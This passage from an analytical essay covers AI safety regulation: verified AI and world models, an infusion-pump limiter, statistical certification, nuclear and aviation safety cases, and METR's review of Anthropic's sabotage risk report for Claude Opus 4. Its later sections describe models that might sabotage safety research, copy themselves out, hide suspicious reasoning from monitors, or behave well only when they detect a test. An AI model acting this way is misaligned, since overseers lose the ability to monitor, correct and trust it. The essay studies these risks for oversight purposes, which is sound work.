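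His point about monitoring seems wrong insofar as the guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, and the monitor checks for a mismatch. The complaint about domains is harder to answer. Ammann says the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. Those exceptions include many of the AI uses that regulators have to deal with.

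### How much a world model has to know

Critics raised a more basic problem in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and the specification forbids any program that interferes with the computer's monitoring. Some programs might interfere by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. The world model would have to predict which programs do this. If it can't, a conservative verifier has to reject every program, because any of them might. One critic wrote that telling the programs apart probably requires "nearly as much intelligence as our AI has".

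If that is right, much of the saving from easy checking disappears, because somebody would have to build a second system almost as capable as the first, in a form people can read, and the regulator would have to review it. The same critic doubted that anyone could prove much about a model too slow to run on many inputs.

A defender of the paper replied that the model only has to predict the variables that the specification mentions. People can prove that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users, and that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. A proof that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer, or never tampers with a particular sensor, might also need only a modest model.

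The critic objected that those few variables can depend on almost anything that happens in between, and that engineers can already check bridges and some properties of software with existing tools. The scheme is worthwhile only if there are properties that existing tools can't verify but a model much less capable than the AI can. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could be used to check whether chemicals designed by an AI are harmful to swallow, even if the model leaves out many things the AI has learned. This is a good candidate, but nobody has such a model, and Dickson thinks nobody will have one soon.

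A regulator can avoid part of the problem by choosing specifications that forbid actions instead of outcomes. For example, proving that no program written by the AI runs outside a particular machine requires a model of that machine and its connections, while proving that no such program does any damage requires a model of everything those programs might reach. But a ban on actions also blocks harmless and useful ones, as the whitelist does.

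### What the limiter's proof assumes

The pump's limiter forbids an action, and its specification is very simple. The patient is safe only if all of the following are also true.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is about the installed code | The maker ships a later version, or the compiler adds a fault | An outside engineer rebuilds the program from the proven source and compares it with the one in the pump |
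| The processor and memory work as the proof supposes | A faulty memory cell changes the stored maximum | The maker adds self-tests and a second processor that repeats the comparison |
| Nothing bypasses the limiter | The service port drives the motor directly | An engineer opens a pump and traces every connection to the motor |
| The motor delivers the amount it receives as a number | A gear wears down | A hospital technician runs the pump into a measuring cylinder |
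| The bag contains the stated concentration | The pharmacy supplies a bag ten times too strong | A pharmacist checks the bag against the prescription |
| The clock keeps five minutes between doses | The pump restarts repeatedly and gives a dose each time | A test laboratory forces restarts and times the doses with its own clock |
| The sensor readings are right | A loose sensor makes the network request L all night | A nurse takes a separate measurement |
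| L is a safe dose | Doctors derived L from adults, and the patient is a baby | A pharmacologist reviews the trial data |
| The patient resembles the people in the trials | Failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly | A doctor orders blood tests and adjusts the treatment |

A regulator can examine the wiring, the clock's behaviour after a restart and the evidence for L once, when it licenses the design. It can compare the code at each release. But a gear can wear down in any pump, and the bag and the patient change all the time. For these, a regulator can only check that the maker and the hospital have made someone responsible for checking them.

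Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a deployed machine needs intensive, continuous physical inspection. This seems too pessimistic for the wiring, which one thorough inspection and some spot checks should cover. The conclusion is closer to the truth for the bag and the patient, although hospitals do much of that checking anyway. Dickson also points out that people who use an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine. To address this, Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which somebody would have to examine.

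The maker could prove more about the pump, for example that no patient receives more than 4L in any hour. The limiter would then have to read the clock, so the theorem would depend on the clock being right. If the clock ran 10% fast, the patient could receive about 10% more over a day than the specification allows, even though the proof about the code would still be valid. A specification that covers more of what matters for the patient's safety also has more assumptions for a reviewer to check.

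### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally had two aims, according to Ammann, who now directs it. The first was to demonstrate that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that success to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The first major change to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme came from the speed of AI progress. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, says every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. Shortly before applications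 for that work closed, he expected to reject them all, and ARIA stopped the competition.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect those connections. Its specification would mostly cover which messages get through, so the proof would require far less modeling of the world than a proof about the grid itself.

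The May 2026 thesis, which redirected the machine-learning money, added a political reason. Because consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, Ammann turned to making society more resilient. A gatekeeper protects the public only if developers use it, so without consensus it depends on regulators who can require its use. Verified software in a water system protects the public even against an AI whose developer hasn't agreed to any safeguards.

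ARIA's reasons for the change did not include a failed attempt to model physical systems, so the change is only weak evidence for Dickson's view. The thesis still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but it starts with software, where the critics think proofs are most practical. For subjects such as epidemics, climate and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, and a consistent epidemic model can still predict the wrong number of deaths.

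She expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops tools to help people audit them. The tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the pump, a tool might flag that the specification sets no limit on the hourly total, but a pharmacologist would still have to decide what total is dangerous. Another part of the programme studies how the people affected could agree on acceptable levels of risk. If the auditing tools work, they would reduce the cost of review, which proof checkers do not, but nobody yet knows by how much.

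### Certification in two stages

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on a statistical test. A public authority decides how often the system may fail, and the test estimates whether it fails less often than that. The certificate requires neither a world model nor a proof about the network.

In Stage One, the authority sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of conditions ε in which the system has to work. Levy and Perl's example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The conditions include glare, a scratched lens and noise from an ageing sensor. The authority divides the permitted risk among them, giving each condition i a weight ωᵢ for how often it occurs:

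Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Suppose δ is one in a million, glare is present 5% of the time, and the network fails on one in 100,000 images with glare. Glare alone then contributes a risk of 0.05 × 0.00001, or one in two million, which is half of the permitted risk.

Engineers can't calculate δ, because it represents how much harm society will accept. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which allows some accidents for the sake of mobility. They say no major jurisdiction has yet set a δ for high-risk AI. A regulator would have to defend its choice in public, and would need data on how often each condition occurs on real roads.

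The developer carries out Stage Two. Outside bodies can repeat the test, since they only have to send inputs to the system and don't need its weights. A tool called RoMA examines one image at a time:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image that the network labels correctly.
2. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. It tests whether these numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
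4. From the curve, it calculates how often the confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold.

Another tool, gRoMA, averages the results over a random sample of images and adds a margin for sampling error. A regulator would have to confirm that the images represent real driving and that the cars use the tested system. It would also have to require a new certificate after every material update.

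The margin is a serious problem for very small failure rates. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true average of n independent results between 0 and 1 exceeds the measured average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 99% confidence, this gives n = ln(100)/(2t²). A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images, which is feasible. But Levy and Perl use aviation's target of one in a billion for the braking system. They note that the developer can calculate the sample size in advance but don't give the figure. Even with a measured failure rate of zero, the margin could be no larger than a billionth, so the formula requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second.

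The simpler rule for clean runs would need only 4.6 billion failure-free trials for the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept without testing a real one. Their target is also a rate per hour, while the test produces a rate per altered image. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many images the car processes in an hour and how many it must misread before it fails to brake.

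The bell curve is also a problem when estimating very rare failures. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand copies will almost certainly contain nothing that far out. A normality test on that sample mostly checks the middle of the curve, so the estimate for the far tail depends on assuming that the curve still fits there. Comparisons with exact results are encouraging for ordinary purposes. In one test with typing errors in text, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

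For language models, typing errors often produce results that fail the normality test even after rescaling. Levy and Perl then suggest changing the range of inputs until the results pass, for example by swapping in words with similar meanings instead of mistyping letters. A regulator should be reluctant to accept this, because ε was chosen in Stage One to describe how people will use the system, and they will keep making typing errors.

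RoMA also starts from images the network labels correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses in perfect conditions. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside ε, and they warn that random sampling can miss a small group of inputs that cause a catastrophe. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could also pass.

Stage One would still be useful if Stage Two relied on different evidence. For example, a regulator could set δ for the pump, accept the limiter's proof for the risk of a single large dose, and require inspections and clinical records for the other risks.

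## How regulators have handled proofs and safety cases in other industries

Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have combined proofs, tests and inspections for decades. Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board was one of the first to demand something close to a proof. In 1989 it would not let the new Darlington nuclear station near Toronto start up until the owner had checked the station's safety software mathematically.

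### Darlington's shutdown software

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent systems for stopping the chain reaction in an emergency. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011, *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*). The owner, Ontario Hydro, had expected computers to save it about C$1 million.

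For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. In 1982 the Board told Ontario Hydro that it had no objection in principle to software. Five years later, the Board could not tell from the documents whether the programs did what they should, and it hired the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser. Parnas recommended rewriting the programs so that people could review them. Ontario Hydro refused because the existing code had a good test record and new code might contain new faults. In 1989 the two sides agreed that Ontario Hydro could keep the code if it showed that the code matched its specification and did nothing else.

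The first of three teams wrote the requirements as tables listing every range of conditions and the output required in each. If the ranges cover every possible reading, no case is missing. The second team derived a similar table from each piece of code, and the third compared the two sets. Richard Taylor, a consultant to the Board, needed a month or two to learn the notation. He then wrote many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro whenever his results differed from its own. The formal inspection began in August 1989 and ended in February 1990, when the Board licensed the station for full power.

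Craigen and colleagues report that verification took 35 person-years and C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Bill Kelly, a retired engineer who worked on the project, gives much higher figures. In his slides, *Parnas Tables*, he first estimates $18 million, apparently by assuming that sixty people worked sixty hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, which would be about 104 person-years. He later says that the cost was over $30 million. His estimate seems high, because the people Craigen and colleagues interviewed remembered no more than 25 to 30 working on the verification at once. However, most of what they described concerned only one of the two systems.

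The delay may have cost more than the verification. Ontario Hydro was paying C$20 million a month in interest on a station it couldn't run, and the software delayed the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps by as much as a year. Interest over that period would be between C$40 million and C$240 million, although Parnas notes that vibration and faulty bearings also delayed the station.

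People who took part disagree about whether the exercise made the reactors safer. Parnas says it uncovered a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Kelly says the money bought no increase in safety, and that the proofs left out the compiler, the timing and the small operating system underneath. Craigen and colleagues report that engineers changed the code in a few places where safety was at stake, so "no increase" seems too strong. Kelly's criticism of the omissions is still fair, and they closely resemble the assumptions in seL4's first proof.

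The Board accepted the software only for the short term. It allowed no changes, because any change might have meant repeating the whole verification, and it told Ontario Hydro to redesign the programs. For the new version, engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start and put each part that was likely to change in its own module. They specified constants as ranges, so that changing a value within its range would not require a new proof. They verified the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which was easier than verifying the code directly against the requirements.

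The regulator reviewed this version by sampling. Once the developers had finished, it picked a "slice" of the system and had them walk through it from requirements to code. Wassyng and colleagues consider this an excellent model for certification, because developers who can't predict the slice have to do everything properly. Wassyng worked on the original verification and the group helped to develop the method, so they are not neutral.

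Regulators who inspect a random sample of a system's modules can detect careless work much more reliably than a single dangerous mistake. If one module in ten is faulty, an inspector who picks 20 at random has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty module. But if only one in 200 is faulty, the same inspector has a 90% chance of picking no faulty modules.

### Sizewell B

Britain did a similar exercise for Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that began generating power in 1995. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down, also runs on software. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts again examined code that programmers had already written. They used MALPAS, a tool that works out what each path through a program does so that a person can compare the result with the specification.

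Two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the station's owner, also developed a way to show that the program in the memory chips was equivalent to the source code. This addressed an assumption behind the pump's proof, that the compiler introduced no faults. Nuclear Electric's spending on the analysis is much less well documented than Ontario Hydro's.

For the protection software at Sizewell B, the British regulator wanted evidence that the developers had worked to a high standard and that people independent of them had examined the finished product. It did not need to believe that the software was nearly perfect, because the plant has a second protection system that doesn't depend on software. The original target was about one failure in ten thousand demands. By the 3/n rule, testers could support that with 30,000 failure-free simulated emergencies, which was practical to run.

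### Proofs in aviation and computer security

Aviation authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and examine software only as part of a particular aircraft. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that this is because the hazards are in the software's surroundings and not in its code. For example, a program that is harmless in a simulator could be fatal in an autopilot.

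The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. Its requirements are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Developers normally have to test every requirement and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs if they justify the assumptions and show that the method is sound.

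A proof doesn't run the code, so the usual measurements don't apply. The developer must instead show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unexplained functions or flows of data. Some tests on the real computer are still required. The standard therefore lets a proof replace a particular piece of evidence, but the authority still asks about completeness and the hardware. Airbus used proofs in place of some tests of individual program units on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

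Few companies have followed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the industry relies mainly on code reviews, automated analysis and testing, and uses very little formal verification. Even so, they know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its specification. They attribute all software-related accidents in these aircraft to errors in deciding what the system had to do. If they are right, requiring proofs would improve how aviation checks software against its specification, which is already the part of its process that works best.

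The Common Criteria, the computer security standard that the seL4 team used for its cost comparison, has seven assurance levels. At the top level, the developer must specify the product's security functions and its design in a formal language and prove that the two correspond, but doesn't have to prove anything about the code. A laboratory approved by a government body evaluates the product, and that body issues the certificate.

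The vendor writes the document that lists the threats the product should withstand and its expected conditions of use. A high level means the laboratory checked the product thoroughly against this document. A certified product can still be unsafe on an open network if the vendor assumed it would be used only on a closed one.

These certificates are also not always accepted abroad. Since 2014, the countries in the international recognition agreement have generally accepted each other's certificates only up to the second level, or up to the fourth where they have agreed on common requirements for that type of product. Governments are reluctant to rely on a foreign laboratory's judgement at the higher levels, where judgement matters most, whereas anyone can rerun a proof checker and get the same answer.

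The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to study how proofs could help certify neural networks. In 2023 it published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The report's example is a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical bearing has left. The researchers specified properties an engineer would expect, for example that a small sensor error changes the estimate only slightly and that the estimate falls as signs of wear increase. They then checked these properties with verifiers of the kind that compete in VNN-COMP.

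These properties are a better basis for regulation than most VNN-COMP questions because they come from engineers' knowledge of how bearings wear out. But a maintenance aid with a few sensors is a small and well-understood application, and the project was research, not an approval. EASA treats such proofs as one possible way to meet some of its objectives for machine learning. They do not replace test data or the analysis of what happens if the estimate is wrong.

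### How a safety case gets reviewed

Britain's nuclear and offshore industries rely on safety cases for whole installations. According to the UK government, companies that hold nuclear site licences have primary responsibility for safety and must demonstrate that they follow relevant good practice. Each company writes its safety case and arranges its own independent review. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then examine the parts that matter most, ask questions and decide whether to permit the next step.

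The regulator stays involved after accepting a safety case. ONR (2026) describes a visit to Sizewell B about two and a half weeks into a planned shutdown, when half of the scheduled inspections were complete. The inspector looked at a sample of a pressure systems specialist's examinations instead of repeating them. The visit was partly meant to help ONR decide whether the reactor could restart.

Britain introduced safety cases for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and explain how the operator controls them. Inspectors later visit the platform to check that the controls exist and work, because a review of the document can reveal omitted hazards but not broken equipment. The operator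 must also have an independent verifier examine safety-critical equipment such as fire pumps.

Wassyng and colleagues favour safety cases but warn that reviewers have little theory to guide them. Nobody can say in general how much extra testing makes up for a missing analysis, or how to find gaps in an argument that all hazards are covered. Developers also present their cases in such different ways that reviewers find it hard to build expertise.

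### What NuScale's review cost

NuScale Power's application to certify its small nuclear reactor design allows an unusually good comparison between the cost of making a safety argument and the cost of reviewing it. The American company submitted the application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016. It serves the same purpose as a safety case, although American law doesn't call it one.

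NuScale Power says it spent over $500 million and more than two million hours of work developing the information for its application. The application had over 12,000 pages, and the company gave the NRC more than two million pages of supporting material for its audits. The company says the first of the review's six phases took 115,000 hours.

The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023) is the best guide to the staff time a whole review takes. It lists hours for six unnamed design certifications, which ranged from 108,000 to 257,104 and averaged 179,395. The NRC charged $290 an hour in 2022. These totals exclude discussions before the application. NuScale's took 43,000 hours and cost more than $11 million, according to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*.

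| What the comparison includes | NuScale | NRC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, with only the first phase of the review | 2,000,000 | 115,000 | 17 |
| Hours, with an average full review and the earlier discussions | 2,000,000 | 222,000 | 9 |
| Hours, with the longest full review and the earlier discussions | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 7 |
| Money, with an average full review and the earlier discussions | $500 million | $63 million | 8 |
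| Money, with the longest full review and the earlier discussions | $500 million | $86 million | 6 |

Reviewing the design therefore probably took between a seventh and a ninth as much work as producing it. The fees are plausible, because *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (Bradford, 2015) reports that designers of large reactors paid the NRC about $50–75 million for certification. It also mentions a small-reactor developer that had spent $300 million on its design, of which only $4 million went to the NRC. That ratio of 75 to 1 overstates how much more design costs than review, because the company had not yet applied and the main review was still to come.

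NuScale's two million hours include part of the building work (designing the reactor) and the proving work (testing it and constructing the argument). They don't include constructing a power station, which is a much larger job. The NRC's hours are almost all review. The ratio of the NRC's hours to NuScale's is close to the rough estimate for seL4, where reading the specification might take 15% of the effort of building the kernel. The difference is far smaller than the hundred-thousandfold one between building seL4 and running its proof checker.

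NuScale made the review longer by filing before it had finished the design. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), the company had not finished designing the piping or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system. When the tests led to changes, the staff had to review that part again. They tracked 29 especially difficult issues. One was whether emergency cooling could redistribute the neutron-absorbing boron and let the chain reaction restart. The staff also did their own calculations instead of relying on NuScale's.

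Some of the 42-month review was wasted. The NRC admits that reviewers didn't always know how much their topic mattered to the overall risk, so they spent too long on some minor topics. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blames high costs and delays partly on regulators who put process ahead of outcome, in a system that punishes failure but can't reward success. A better-organised regulator might achieve a ratio higher than nine without missing anything important.

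NuScale later raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts. The NRC and its advisers did a "delta review", which focused on the differences between the two designs. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power’s Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025), NuScale applied on January 1, 2023, and the NRC approved the design in May 2025. Approval thus took about 29 months, more than two-thirds as long as the original review.

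### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also spend time and money on a safety case and learn very little from it. In 2005, Britain's Ministry of Defence approved a safety case for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air duct, and all fourteen people on board died.

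Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft accident, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work. The Ministry of Defence's project team failed to notice how much was missing, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, didn't examine the work properly. Haddon-Cave thought that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

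The Ministry operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and approved it, so nobody with enough independence had the job of deciding whether to reject it. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010 in response to the inquiry.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an independent regulator, delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

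Some of the FAA's own specialists did not know that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. Delegation saves a regulator a lot of work, but the people who know the design best then answer to the company seeking approval. Private auditors checking AI systems would face a similar conflict of interest.

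Bloomfield and Rushby call the Boeing 737 MAX a typical but extreme case of what they consider the most common failure in aviation. The engineers didn't properly account for how likely a sensor was to fail or what would happen if it did. A proof that the MCAS code met its specification would probably have succeeded, because the software largely did what Boeing had designed it to do.

### Leveson's objection and Assurance 2.0

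Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, thinks the format of a safety case encourages such mistakes. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complains that there is very little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

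She had worked this way at Darlington as a consultant to Ontario Hydro. Engineers started from a dangerous outcome, such as the reactor failing to shut down, and worked backwards through the code to see what could cause it. Craigen and colleagues report that this analysis found no error that could have caused a hazard but led to 42 changes to the code. According to Kelly, however, the Board considered verification based on her method inadequate and still required the comparison of tables. Working backwards from accidents can reveal that a specification is dangerous, which comparing tables cannot do because it checks only whether the code matches the specification.

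Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, accept much of the criticism. Their revised method, Assurance 2.0, requires reviewers to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the claim that every dose passes through the pump's limiter, one defeater is that the service port can drive the motor directly. The case must either include evidence that resolves this defeater or list it as a remaining risk that somebody has accepted. The goal is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no realistic new information would change the decision.

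The method also asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Let a be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of its weight is

(a − b) / (a + b)

Suppose an engineer traces the pump's wiring and finds no bypass. If there is none, she is certain to find none, so a = 1. If there is one, she might miss it 5% of the time, so b = 0.05 and the weight is about 0.9. If the evidence is instead a day of treatment without an overdose, b might be 0.99, because a hidden service port would rarely cause an overdose in a single day. The weight then falls to 0.005. A model that conceals an objective is as likely to produce clean test results as one that doesn't, so a and b are equal and the weight is zero.

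In principle, this is a good way to counter confirmation bias, because a reviewer has to ask what would have happened if the claim were false. But somebody has to think of the defeaters and estimate b. A developer can list weak objections and answer them all, and the Nimrod team could have filled in the forms with as little thought as before. Assurance 2.0 seems most useful to a reviewer who gains nothing from an approval. Little evidence exists yet on how many hazards it catches in practice.

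### When regulators did well, and what AI lacks

The regulators at Darlington and Sizewell B each examined a small system with one job. Darlington's shutdown software read measurements and decided whether to stop the reactor, while other computers ran the plant. The regulator insisted on this separation, which Wassyng and colleagues say was of "immeasurable importance" for the safety guarantees. In many AI products, the main safeguard is further training of the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

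In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend the same kind of separation for AI. They would treat every learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check what it does. Regulators would then assess the complete system in its intended use, as they do with aircraft. This approach suits a self-driving car or the pump, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, where the checker might itself have to be an AI. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard artificial general intelligence as remote, which many AI researchers would dispute, but their case for external checks doesn't depend on that view.

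The nuclear and aviation regulators also had decades of accidents and operating records to show them what could go wrong. The maker of a general-purpose model often doesn't know who will use it or for what, so it can't list the hazards in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that the Guaranteed Safe AI scheme explicitly addresses only three: the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. It leaves out the search for hazards, the check that the specification covers them, and the overall safety case. They consider the three omitted steps the most difficult and the most likely to fail.

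Agreement on the standard of proof made a large difference at Darlington. The first review was slow and bitter, partly because the two sides were inventing the method as they went, and Craigen and colleagues were told that completion was always "two weeks away". By the time of the redesign, Ontario Hydro and the regulator had agreed in advance which documents the engineers would produce and what they had to show. AI developers and governments have no comparable agreement on what evidence would suffice for a powerful model.

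The Board could also refuse the licence, and every month of refusal cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million. It had far fewer staff than the companies it regulated, but it could hire people such as Parnas and Taylor, who knew enough to write the proofs themselves. The Ministry of Defence could reject the Nimrod safety case but lacked the independence and expertise to see that it should. The FAA could refuse approval and had many experts, but some of them didn't know what they were supposed to be checking.

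Finally, the designs changed little, if at all. The Board prohibited changes to Darlington's first software, and the NRC took more than two years to approve a more powerful version of a reactor it already knew well. AI companies release new models several times a year and adjust existing ones in between. A regulator that took 29 months to review one update would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model.

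## What reviews of AI safety arguments have shown so far

Outsiders have reviewed safety arguments about AI in weeks or months. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published five reviews of documents by the American developer Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026. As an outside reviewer, METR could criticise Anthropic's arguments but had no power to stop a release.

### Four kinds of argument

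In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors distinguish four ways to argue that a model is safe. The developer can claim that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it (control), or that the model could cause one but won't, because it behaves as people intend (trustworthiness). If people can no longer judge a very capable model, they can rely on the advice of another AI system that has earned their trust (deference).

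The pump's limiter supports a control argument, since no dose above L gets through it whatever the network outputs. Control is the argument that can most easily rest on a structural claim, but only if every action has to pass through the safeguard. For a language model, the safeguard is often a second model that monitors the main model's activity and flags anything suspicious. Any claim about how often it detects a problem is behavioural and needs testing in a way that f(r) ≤ L does not. The evidence for inability and trustworthiness is also mostly behavioural. Developers give the model hard tasks to see whether it fails, or put it in situations that might elicit misbehaviour.

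Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. They count training and adding safeguards as development, so the explanation matters before any customer gets the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) approach safety cases from safety engineering and law and want to rethink their foundations. A safety case covers a stated use, which is hard to specify for a general-purpose model that people use in thousands of contexts. In practice, the developer has to choose some of the ways the model could cause disaster and argue about those.

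### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4 leading to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as tampering with the results of safety research. It doesn't include helping a person build a weapon.

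Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says the team had planned to make three largely independent arguments, about capability, alignment and control. These correspond to Clymer's categories of inability, trustworthiness and control arguments. Independence would have been valuable because, if each argument had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong independently of the others, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand.

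None of the three arguments was strong enough. Bowman says that without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that something in a conversation would occasionally make a model act out of character. No leading developer, including Anthropic, had all the infrastructure a convincing control argument would need.

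The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, each starting with a critical action by the model, such as copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions in a government. It then made a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's safeguards, and explained in a couple of pages per pathway why those claims implied that the risk was low. The result was about 60 pages long.

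This took six months, and most of the later work was gathering information. The team talked to hundreds of people to answer questions such as who would notice if the model did something odd, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. The team discovered that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three of the pathways. This work is similar to tracing the pump's wiring, except that much of what has to be traced is the habits of a company's staff.

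Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the argument for its safety came out in October, so the finished argument could not have informed the release decision. Bowman expects later arguments to be quicker because they can reuse this work. He avoids calling the document a safety case because in other industries the term implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

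### What METR found in the first case

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an outside reviewer, received unredacted drafts, a critique by a separate team inside Anthropic, and sample data from the company's tests of the model. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to depend on.

Some of these concerned the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic's monitors read for signs of trouble. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text, which then becomes weaker evidence. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

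This is the best example in METR's reviews of what human review can do that a proof checker can't. The argument might have been logically valid and still contained the wrong answer. METR found the problem by asking about a premise, and Anthropic's staff then had to investigate because only they had the records.

METR had fewer ways to confirm what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers, but by publication it had spoken to only one, who broadly agreed with those answers. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones.

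An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain. It found no critical issues, meaning ones likely to change the conclusion. The remaining significant issues were that the model might act on bad goals without writing about them, that it might recognise when someone was testing it, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard some of the sabotage would be.

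METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. Its judgement relied heavily on this argument, which weakens as models become more capable.

### Weaker evidence for stronger models

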